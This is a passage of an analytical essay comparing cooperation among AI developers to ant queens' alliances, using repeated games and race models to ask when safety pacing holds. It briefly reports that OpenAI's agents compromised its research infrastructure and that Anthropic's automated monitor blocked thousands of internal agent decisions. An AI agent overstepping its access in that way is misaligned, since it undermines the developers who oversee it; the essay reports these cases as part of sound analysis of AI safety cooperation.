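| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December | Executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI attended the launch | Shared, proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harm | Not intended to shape regulation |

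The accord is the most specific of the three. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines that the signatories agreed on at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for checking that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. The accord's main results were still to come at the time of the meeting.

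The accord has already had some influence. OpenAI said it made its November agreements with evaluators partly to meet its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds that explanation plausible but less reassuring than it sounds, because the accord requires less than the employee-like access Altman promised two weeks before the accord.

Meta and Nvidia signed too, although Zuckerberg and Huang had helped stop the earlier plan for a regulator. A company gives up little by signing a voluntary accord, and the accord may reduce the demand for something stricter. Companies can therefore sign even if they disagree about the danger, so their signatures are weak evidence that they share Amodei's fears.

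Membership changes from one set of commitments to the next. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris call, and neither did the US and Chinese governments, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports. But Google DeepMind executives attended when King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the launch came days after American companies jointly warned that AI threatens cybersecurity.

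In all three cases, the companies make similar promises to the public or to a government. They give each other little, and if one withdrew, the others would lose a co-signatory but no money, staff or technology.

### Rivals all the same

The companies have kept competing while they discuss restraint. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic held back the general release of some newer models until it could better detect misuse, but it still had new products to sell.

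Even the 2025 test exchange took place during a dispute. About a month before the two companies published their results, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service by using its coding tools, but said it would still allow access for safety tests and for comparing models. The companies' cooperation on safety testing thus survived a dispute over other uses of Claude.

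Other signs suggest a harder attitude toward rivals. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to human-level AI first, and to help it instead. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* reports that the company's 2026 principles no longer contain this promise. Its removal changed no one's behaviour, because the situation it covered had never arisen. But it was OpenAI's only commitment to start helping a rival when the temptation to keep competing would be greatest.

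Amodei thinks competition can promote safety. In his second essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in the same practices. If he is right, rivals can improve each other's behaviour without an alliance. He says the method works best when the most careful company is also in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the race.

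### A cartel in the name of safety?

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a cartel under the guise of safety. He wrote that he did not dispute the need for rules, but questioned who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports both his complaint and Altman's defence of coordination. Altman thought it was good for the industry to work together to make sure it had enough time to act safely, because people become frightened when they suspect that some companies will not do the right thing.

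Two months later, Cohere signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits Gomez's earlier objection to a small group setting the terms, since the Paris call was open to companies of Cohere's size.

The charge of a cartel combines two complaints, that the developers limit supply, as cartels usually do, and that they exclude competitors. The developers have not agreed to limit supply. They keep releasing models, and Anthropic's delay is its own decision. The complaint about exclusion is stronger. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, were not expected to be in SAFA's first round of evaluations but could come under its standards later. That would spare them the cost of the tests at first, but by the time they had to follow the rules, their larger competitors could already have written them.

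Critics of pacing raise a similar problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the field and preparing to sell shares when it called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that preserves the current ranking benefits the leading company. That is a reason to examine the terms of a slowdown closely, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented, since the leader may sincerely believe in the danger and also stand to profit from slowing down.

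The Chinese newspaper Global Times has also made this accusation, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. It described Amodei's first essay as an attempt to hold back China through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". That reading is understandable, because Amodei supports export controls and wants to slow American developers without letting Chinese ones overtake them.

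In the second essay, Amodei answers the charge of self-dealing by arguing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they had followed the rules. His principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would not have to pay for evaluators and audits.

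thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but fears that the rules would be too easy to satisfy, because a company that wanted to could write a risk report that met the requirements and revealed little. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, has the opposite fear. He argues that rules for companies with armies of lawyers would let those companies shape them and close the club behind them, and that Amodei says nothing about who would watch the officials with the power to stop a model.

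Both fears could come true under the same law. The large developers might find its tests easy because they had helped design them, while a newcomer that reached the frontier would have to build a compliance department before it could compete. Much would depend on whether the agency could afford its own experts or had to borrow them from the companies it regulated.

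## How closely do AI developers resemble the queens?

In most ant species with joint founding, the queens satisfy all four premises of the argument by analogy. AI developers satisfy some of them only partly, which changes how their alliances are likely to end.

### Similar, but not quite unrelated

Premise 1 requires partners who are alike and who gain nothing just because another does well. The leading developers are alike in that they train the same kind of model on the same kind of chips and compete for the same staff and customers. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company were within 25 points of each other, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Under the chess rating formula, on which Arena's scale is based, the 22-point gap between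 first and fourth place means that voters would prefer the first model to the fourth about 53 per cent of the time.

AI developers are less clearly unrelated than the queens. Amodei and several of his co-founders worked at OpenAI before they started Anthropic. Microsoft has invested in both companies, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. An ownership stake works much like r in Hamilton's rule. If a company owned a tenth of a rival, it would benefit from helping the rival whenever the rival gained more than ten times what the company lost by helping. This tie is weak, but stronger than the one between desert harvester ant queens, where the other queen would have to gain more than 33 times what the helper lost.

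The largest ties are contracts for computing power. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with Musk's company, SpaceXAI, and at least $110 billion with Amazon, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports another agreement, to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google. Once all the capacity is running, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $9.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

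SpaceXAI would therefore lose a great deal if Anthropic failed, whereas a queen whose partner dies after the workers emerge loses little. But a supplier earns more when its customer trains more models, so the contract gives SpaceXAI a reason to keep Anthropic in business but no reason to help it slow down. Where such contracts exist, cooperation on safety could collapse while the business relationship continues. Kahawatungu does not list OpenAI among the suppliers, so the queens remain a better model for OpenAI and Anthropic than for Anthropic and Google.

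### No brood to inherit

Fire ant queens can come and go while they dig. Bernasconi and Strassmann note that once the queens close the entrance, the size of the group is fixed. From then on, everything the queens produce goes into one brood, and the survivor keeps all of it.

Developers keep their models, staff and revenue separate. If OpenAI closed, Anthropic would not inherit its models. Anthropic might win many of OpenAI's customers and hire some of its researchers, but it could do that whether or not the two had cooperated. In this respect developers resemble neighbouring young colonies that raid each other more than queens that share a nest.

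This makes a fight to the death less likely. A queen whose workers have emerged should fight even against poor odds, because she can expect almost nothing if she leaves. A developer that leaves an alliance keeps its whole business, and it could seize little by staying to fight. It is more likely to quietly stop sending warnings, or to stop following an agreement while keeping its name on it. But because a developer loses so little by leaving, an alliance could also end sooner, and over smaller disagreements, than a nest of queens does.

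Some contributions do remain with the alliance after a developer leaves. A developer can't take back a warning once its rivals have read it, for example. The proposed standards body, SAFA, could also become worth controlling, because a member that dominated it could write rules that suited its own models and burdened everyone else's. As the developers build more together, each will lose more by leaving, and they will have more to fight over.

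### A threat from the partners' own work

Premise 2 holds for developers in that they cooperate against shared threats, but the main threat has a different source. Brood raiders come from other nests, whereas AI accidents can start inside the partners' own companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company found its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and that on 20 July it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that using AI to speed up its research could improve its models' capabilities faster than it could develop safety measures, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has similar fears and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details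 how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

The nearest equivalent in an ant nest would be a brood that became more dangerous to the queens as it grew. Anthropic's figures suggest how the danger could grow with use alone. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That is more than 20,000 blocked decisions. Many may have been harmless, but with ten times as many agents and the same block rate, the monitor would have ten times as many to catch.

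The threat of AI accidents may never pass, but that doesn't mean an alliance against it would last indefinitely. The queens fight each other while raids are still going on. A lasting threat keeps partners together only if they still reduce it better together than alone.

A colony that wins a raid gains the loser's brood. A serious accident at one developer may likewise bring its competitors new customers, but they may also face investigations, new regulation and a frightened public. Each developer therefore benefits from its rivals' caution, even if it owns no part of them and would gladly see them lose business. This weakens Premise 1 in a way that ownership does not, because the developers share an interest in safety itself.

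Copying by outsiders is more like a raid by another ant colony. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Chinese developers are therefore unlikely to disappear as competitors soon either.

### What would play the part of the first workers?

The first ant workers end the queens' dependence on each other by bringing in food, which the queens had been supplying from their own bodies. The equivalent for AI developers would have to replace what they get from one another, and the obvious candidate is AI that does AI research. Developers build it, and it then takes over much of the work of building more AI, just as the workers that queens raise take over much of the work of raising more workers.

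In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how far this had gone.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | An automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February |
| Use of agents | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday | More than 90% of the work involves AI at least as a close collaborator |
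| Remaining human role | People set priorities, and stepped in at least once in over half of successful tasks of four to eight hours | People supervise, and Claude is not fully autonomous in any area measured |

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

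These numbers measure how much work the companies give to AI, not how much faster research goes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that the figure of 3.1 does not mean that agents could replace three researchers. Anthropic used AI to rate the work of AI, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that the industry has no standard method, so the two sets of figures cannot show which company is ahead. *When AI Builds AI*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that public evidence on the subject comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies.

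The best outside evidence is a study of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November after 11 weeks with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR found that people remained in control of the research.

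Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates deserve caution. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and warned that people find it hard to give accurate answers to such questions. Yet even if the employees were right, their answers would be compatible with a much smaller overall gain. If AI does a share a of the work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of

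1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Under Amdahl's law, if AI did half of the work 12 times as fast, research as a whole would go 1.85 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, research would go only twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes one such bottleneck at Anthropic, where people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

METR's result has its own weaknesses. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially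 sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That fear is reasonable, but it also means that developers may share less with one another as automated research becomes more valuable.

Even if one developer completely automated its research, that would not by itself end its need for partners, because the safety alliances are supposed to make AI safer and contribute little to making models more capable. To end that need, the automated system would also have to replace what partners do for safety.

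| What a partner can provide | Could a developer's own AI replace it? |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Perhaps most of it, if the AI is capable and trustworthy enough |
| An independent test of the developer's models | Only in part, because the AI doing the testing may share their flaws |
| Warnings of attacks on other companies | No, because the evidence is on those companies' systems |
| Restraint in the partner's own work | No |

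OpenAI also expects an automated AI researcher to work on safety. But it acknowledges in the same document that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and that it cannot assume safety will keep pace. In one sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development to safety. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate, and some safety research depends more on people than on computers. Still, these figures do not suggest that developers will automate safety first.

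A partner's restraint is the hardest thing to replace. However good Anthropic's safety research became, it would not prevent an accident at OpenAI unless OpenAI used it. Faster research makes restraint more valuable because developers have less time to notice problems, but it also means that a delay gives up more progress. At 1.9 times the old pace, a six-week delay gives up what used to take more than 11 weeks.

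Unlike ant workers, then, AI research agents do not make partners unnecessary. An alliance could still end if a developer wrongly concluded that its agents could replace its partners. The first ant workers serve every queen in the nest, and all the queens stop needing each other at about the same time. An AI research agent, however, would belong to one developer, which might lose interest in cooperating while its partners still needed that developer.

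### Can one developer take everything?

The prize in Premise 4 is the colony for a queen, but it is less obvious for developers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that none of the four companies has defined what winning would mean. If the prize is the market for AI models, most evidence suggests that no single developer can currently take it.

The technical lead among AI developers changes hands too often to closely match the queens' situation. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between then and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. These figures somewhat overstate the turnover because Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and counts models instead of companies. For example, it counts OpenAI's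 o1-mini and o1 as separate leaders, though they led consecutively for a combined 194 days. The index also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Even so, no developer has turned a lead into permanent control.

The leading developer also has free open models close behind it. Since January 2026, the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A developer can charge a high price for a new ability only until an open model offers something similar. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* draws the same conclusion from models that run on home computers, and predicts that companies will compete by improving their models or offering better services around them.

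Anthropic's revenue shows that an early leader can't keep rivals out of the market. In 2023, when GPT-4 had no equal, Anthropic's revenue was $41 million. It rose to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Anthropic's position isn't secure either. thezvi thinks it struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, partly because users disliked several of its models. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, so it could be hurt if a few of them switched to rivals.

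Cost, however, is the main barrier to newcomers. thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, which few newcomers could match. That favours a small group of large companies without favouring any one of them.

The case for a single winner depends on what automated research might do to a small lead. Suppose one developer is seven weeks ahead. If its rival's research speeds up to 1.9 times the old pace, the rival can make the same seven weeks of progress in less than four weeks. If only the leader speeds up, it makes 1.9 years of progress in a year while the rival makes one, and its lead grows by almost 11 months.

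The outcome depends on how quickly the acceleration spreads. OpenAI and Anthropic both report it, and staff who change jobs take knowledge with them. The kind of secrecy McCandlish defended would slow the spread, and so would a chip shortage at the companies that are behind. Premise 4 is therefore false in today's market but could become true later.

A developer might also act merely because it expects a single winner. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. A company that believes this has a reason to stop cooperating before any winner has emerged. But if several companies can prosper, partners who no longer need each other can part without trying to destroy one another.

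### What queens cannot do

Nothing suggests that a queen knows the fight is coming. Developers can foresee how an alliance might fail and agree on inspections or terms for leaving while they still trust each other. But foresight could also end the alliance sooner, because a company that expects its partners to defect once they have automated their research may start withholding information now.

The developers understand at least part of this problem. A public statement reproduced by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had similarly argued in June that a developer that paused alone would mostly change who was in the lead. Anthropic later delayed its pretraining for six weeks anyway, so a developer can resist the pressure for at least that long.

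Contracts can make promises binding, and rivals already make commitments to each other that last for years when they agree to buy computing power. But a slowdown is harder to check than a payment. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, in August, the computing power used by models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. In the workloads that OpenAI analysed, increased use by other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall. The restriction was meant to improve security, not to slow research in general, but a contract that covered only the largest models could also shift computing power to other models. To slow research overall, the contract would also have to limit how a developer used the rest of its chips.

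Reputation matters more to a company than to a queen who will fight only once. A developer that breaks a promise still has to recruit researchers and win customers the following year, but those researchers and customers can hold it to account only if they find out about the broken promise. METR warned readers of its study that they would have to trust its judgement more than usual because so much of the evidence was secret.

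Finally, a losing company, unlike a losing queen, can turn to a government for protection. American antitrust law forbids a company to monopolise a market by unfairly shutting out its rivals, which makes Premise 4 harder to satisfy. It also restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, which might include a joint slowdown. The US government could permit a joint slowdown or impose one itself, but The Indian Express names President Trump among those who disagreed with Amodei's call to slow down.

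## When does it pay a partner to leave an alliance?

A developer that leaves an alliance may gain an immediate advantage, such as a few months' lead, but it loses its partners' cooperation afterwards. Game theorists compare the gain with the loss using repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice in every round.

### Staying or leaving

Suppose two developers cooperate by holding back on risky work. Each gets c in every round they both cooperate. A developer that leaves while its partner is still cooperating gets a larger payoff, T, but only once, because the partner then stops cooperating for good. From the next round on, each gets d. After each round, the probability of another round is δ.

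A developer that stays can expect c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Staying therefore pays when

c/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δd/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ (T − c)/(T − d)

| Situation | c | T | d | Lowest δ at which staying pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious threat, modest prize | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The threat fades | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The prize grows | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |

If δ is 0.6, staying is worth 7.5 at first and leaving is worth 6.5, so the alliance holds. Once the threat has faded, staying is worth only 5. If the prize grows instead, leaving is worth 10.5. Either change breaks up the alliance, although in the second case the threat has not faded. A fading threat can also raise d, because a developer without partners has less to fear. If c stayed at 3 and d rose to 2, δ would have to be at least two thirds for the alliance to hold.

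The growing prize puts developers in a situation like the queens' when their workers emerge. But a queen who kills her partner never faces d, because a dead partner can't retaliate. A developer that could drive its rivals out of the market for good would be in the same position, but as long as the rivals survive, they can punish it for leaving.

### A last round

Suppose both developers know the alliance will last exactly ten rounds. In the tenth round, they have no future cooperation to lose, so both leave. In the ninth, each knows the other will leave in the tenth anyway, so cooperating can't secure future cooperation, and both leave then. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so partners who follow it never cooperate. If they don't know which round will be the last, the reasoning doesn't apply, because in any round they may still have future cooperation to lose.

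Laboratory games about AI races include this uncertainty. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two players acting as companies choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. After that, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar game in which unsafe choices brought faster progress but also a growing risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Who chose unsafe development depended not only on attitudes to risk but also on early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. The players were volunteers, not company boards, but the results suggest that a partner may leave an alliance before leaving is in its interest.

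Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that repeated dealings make cooperation between AI companies easier. They add that very fast progress would make the situation more like a game played once. The last round would be the point at which one developer expected automated research to carry it out of the others' reach. Nobody knows when or whether that will happen, and this uncertainty helps sustain cooperation. But a developer that privately expects to reach that point soon might treat its expected date as the last round while its partners still expect years of cooperation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model, in which verification slows the race during development but adds instability at the final breakout.

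### A common enemy

Partners may also cooperate without any threat of retaliation. In 1992 Michael Mesterton-Gibbons and Lee Dugatkin argued that unrelated animals can do so when their surroundings are harsh enough. The harsh surroundings act as a common enemy, and an animal that stops helping hurts itself. Game theorists call this the boomerang effect. It suggests that a worse threat makes an alliance stronger.

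In 2016 the economists Kris De Jaegher and Britta Hoyer showed that a worse threat can also make partners less likely to cooperate. The worse the threat, the less a partner can achieve by cooperating alone, so it has more reason to stop if it doubts that the others will cooperate. De Jaegher and Hoyer called this the sucker effect.

An invented example, loosely based on their model, shows both effects. Two partners share a store worth 10 to each, and each partner can guard one of its two sides. Each attack hits a side at random and destroys the store if that side is unguarded. With one guard, the store survives one attack half the time, two attacks a quarter of the time and four attacks a sixteenth of the time. The table shows how confident a partner must be that the other will guard before guarding is the better choice.

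| Number of attacks | Guarding costs 3 | Guarding costs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guarding always pays | Guarding never pays |
| 2 | At least 10% sure | At least 70% sure |
| 4 | At least 27% sure | At least 61% sure |

When guarding demands little of a partner, a lone guard is worth having against a single attack, so neither partner needs to trust the other. With more attacks, a lone guard is nearly useless, and trust begins to matter. When guarding demands a lot, the partners don't cooperate against a single attack because each would rather take the risk and rely on the other, but this becomes too dangerous when there are more attacks.

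Sharing a warning about a suspicious customer is a form of guarding that requires little sacrifice, while pacing requires a lot. In this example, a growing danger makes pacing easier to sustain, but only between developers who are fairly sure of each other. If the threat becomes milder without disappearing, cooperation that requires little sacrifice could even become more secure. If the attacks stop altogether, nobody has a reason for either kind of guarding.

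### More rivals, closer rivals

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), has a single round. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the probability that no disaster follows. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

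Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader, ahead by Δ, chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. It therefore accepts defeat only if s is no more than Δ/e, so a leader with a small lead and bitter rivals (high e) cannot choose much safety without being overtaken.

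Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams, greater enmity and, more surprisingly, information about capabilities can all increase the danger. The table shows the chance of disaster when e is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

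With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer together, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. A leader that learns it is far ahead can take more, but in this model that doesn't make up for the harm. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later analysis, finds that such information can be helpful or harmful overall, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. The leading developers already know from public leaderboards that they are close, so this kind of information has probably already done most of the harm it can.

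The prospect of a disaster for everyone may not stop the race, and a formula in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains why. The developer that deploys first gets the larger share of the market, and the second gets the smaller. If the system fails, both suffer the same damage, D. Because D appears in both payoffs, it cancels when a developer subtracts one from the other to see whether being first is worthwhile. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that racing is the only rational strategy.

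The subtraction is correct only if the danger is the same whatever the developer does. If its restraint makes a disaster less likely, or persuades a rival to slow down too, D no longer cancels. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues along these lines that racing increases the risk, that racers may overestimate the prize, and that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race.

### When can rivals slow down together?

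Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, built a model to answer this question after Amodei's September essay. Two firms each choose a development speed, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change it at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

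Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard. The outcome depends on how this number compares with two thresholds.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | No lasting joint pacing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two thresholds | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing by both whatever happens | Above 1 |

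Both thresholds contain 1 − g, the speed a firm gives up by keeping pace with safety. The lower one contains α − β because, when both firms race, each loses part of its gain to the other's progress. The upper one contains α because a firm that slows down while its rival races anyway gives up the full benefit of its own progress.

Between the thresholds, the same firms facing the same danger may either race or pace together. At a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms that pace together earn about 16 per cent more over time than two that race, but neither firm can secure that gain alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start.

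If the hazard then fell to 0.45, lasting pacing would become impossible, so a fading threat can end this alliance. But if the threat recedes because safety research speeds up, the alliance may last. At a g of 0.8, the thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4 because pacing slows the firms less. If the hazard were still 0.45 whenever a firm got ahead of safety, pacing would survive but universal racing would not. Alliances for pacing may therefore depend less on how frightened the partners are than on how much speed they must give up to stay safe.

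The model has only two firms, so no third company can overtake them while they wait. It also ignores any harm to the public that doesn't reduce the firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms cared about such harm.

### Promises with conditions

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, list what makes a company more likely to cooperate:

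- confidence that the others will cooperate too;
- a large gain if everyone cooperates;
- a small loss if the others let it down;
- little to gain from letting them down;
- a large loss if nobody cooperates.

These factors affect each other. Suppose two developers play the game only once, with the first set of payoffs from the repeated game, and a developer who cooperates alone gets 0. Leaving is then better whatever the partner does, so trust makes no difference. But if angry customers or a court cut the gain from leaving from 5 to 2.5, a developer should cooperate if it is more than two thirds sure that its partner will.

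*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines developers who can make promises before they race. In the simulation, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, but an unsafe developer may lose everything. If the risk of that loss is below about 33 per cent, everyone is better off if all take it. Above about 78 per cent, safe development prevails without intervention. Between those levels, everyone would do better if all developed safely, but unsafe behaviour spreads because developers copy whoever is most successful.

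A promise not to take risks counts only if both sides make it. Developers who refuse to promise may take risks without penalty, but partners can slow down a developer that promises and then cheats. Over much of the middle range, the most successful developers keep their promise to those who also made it, punish cheats, and take risks with anyone who refused to promise. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers promise and cheat anyway. Punishment by an outside institution gives similar results.

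The simulation builds on *To regulate or not* (2019), in which only the developer who takes the risk suffers from it. This assumption fits a failed product better than a catastrophe that harms everyone. The real alliances also lack the punishment that the result depends on. The White House accord is voluntary, and the planned standards body has published no penalties.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, shows how much the conditions on a commitment matter. Anthropic had pledged to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the revision, it would do so only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. A leader loses least by pausing, so Anthropic is more likely to keep this promise. But if every developer adopted the same rule, only the leader would ever pause, and in a close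 race nobody would.

In June Anthropic described a different condition, saying it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). All developers could follow this rule at once, even in a close race. They might then all pause, or all keep racing while each waited for the others, which is why Fudenberg and Koh's middle range has two outcomes. If Anthropic's lead was small, its six-week delay in November went further than either condition required, because no rival had agreed to match it.

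The other commitment is OpenAI's promise to help a leading rival, which it has since dropped from its principles. Even while the promise was in effect, a rival could hardly have relied on it, because it would have applied near the end of the race, when there might be no later round to retaliate in if OpenAI broke its promise. The charter also left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help.

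### Noticing in time

The repeated-game condition assumes that a partner notices at once when a developer leaves. If it takes k rounds, the developer collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − c)/(T − d)

With c = 3, T = 5 and d = 1, a delay of two rounds raises the lowest δ that sustains cooperation from 0.5 to about 0.71, and a delay of four rounds raises it to about 0.84.

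Fudenberg and Koh find the same problem in their model when firms can hide new systems until they deploy them. A firm that races in secret for a time L builds a lead of L × (1 − g), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If g is one half, six months of secrecy give the firm a lead worth three months of full-speed progress, and its rival may never catch up. Pacing can survive any length of secrecy when the danger is great, but when the danger is moderate, it lasts only if the secrecy is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the period of secrecy.

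This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model information makes races more dangerous. But the teams in that model choose only once, after learning how capable the others are, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what a rival does. An alliance might get most of the benefit of information with less of the harm if evaluators reported whether each developer was keeping to the agreement, but not exactly how capable its models were.

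Faster detection isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with remarks from January 2026 in which Hassabis and Amodei both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused. The paper models firms that cannot restart once they stop. Quick detection lets a firm wait until it has seen its rival stop, and if both wait, neither stops. With very fast detection this problem disappears, because the second firm follows almost immediately. But if each firm thinks it too likely that the other will never stop under any circumstances, both race until disaster strikes.

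Verification can also limit what a partner gains by leaving. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements between states in which chips help to enforce the rules. It argues that an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds least to a partner's chance of winning the race. An agreement that let every partner train a dangerous model but forbade its release would be less stable, because a defector would only need to release the model it had already trained.

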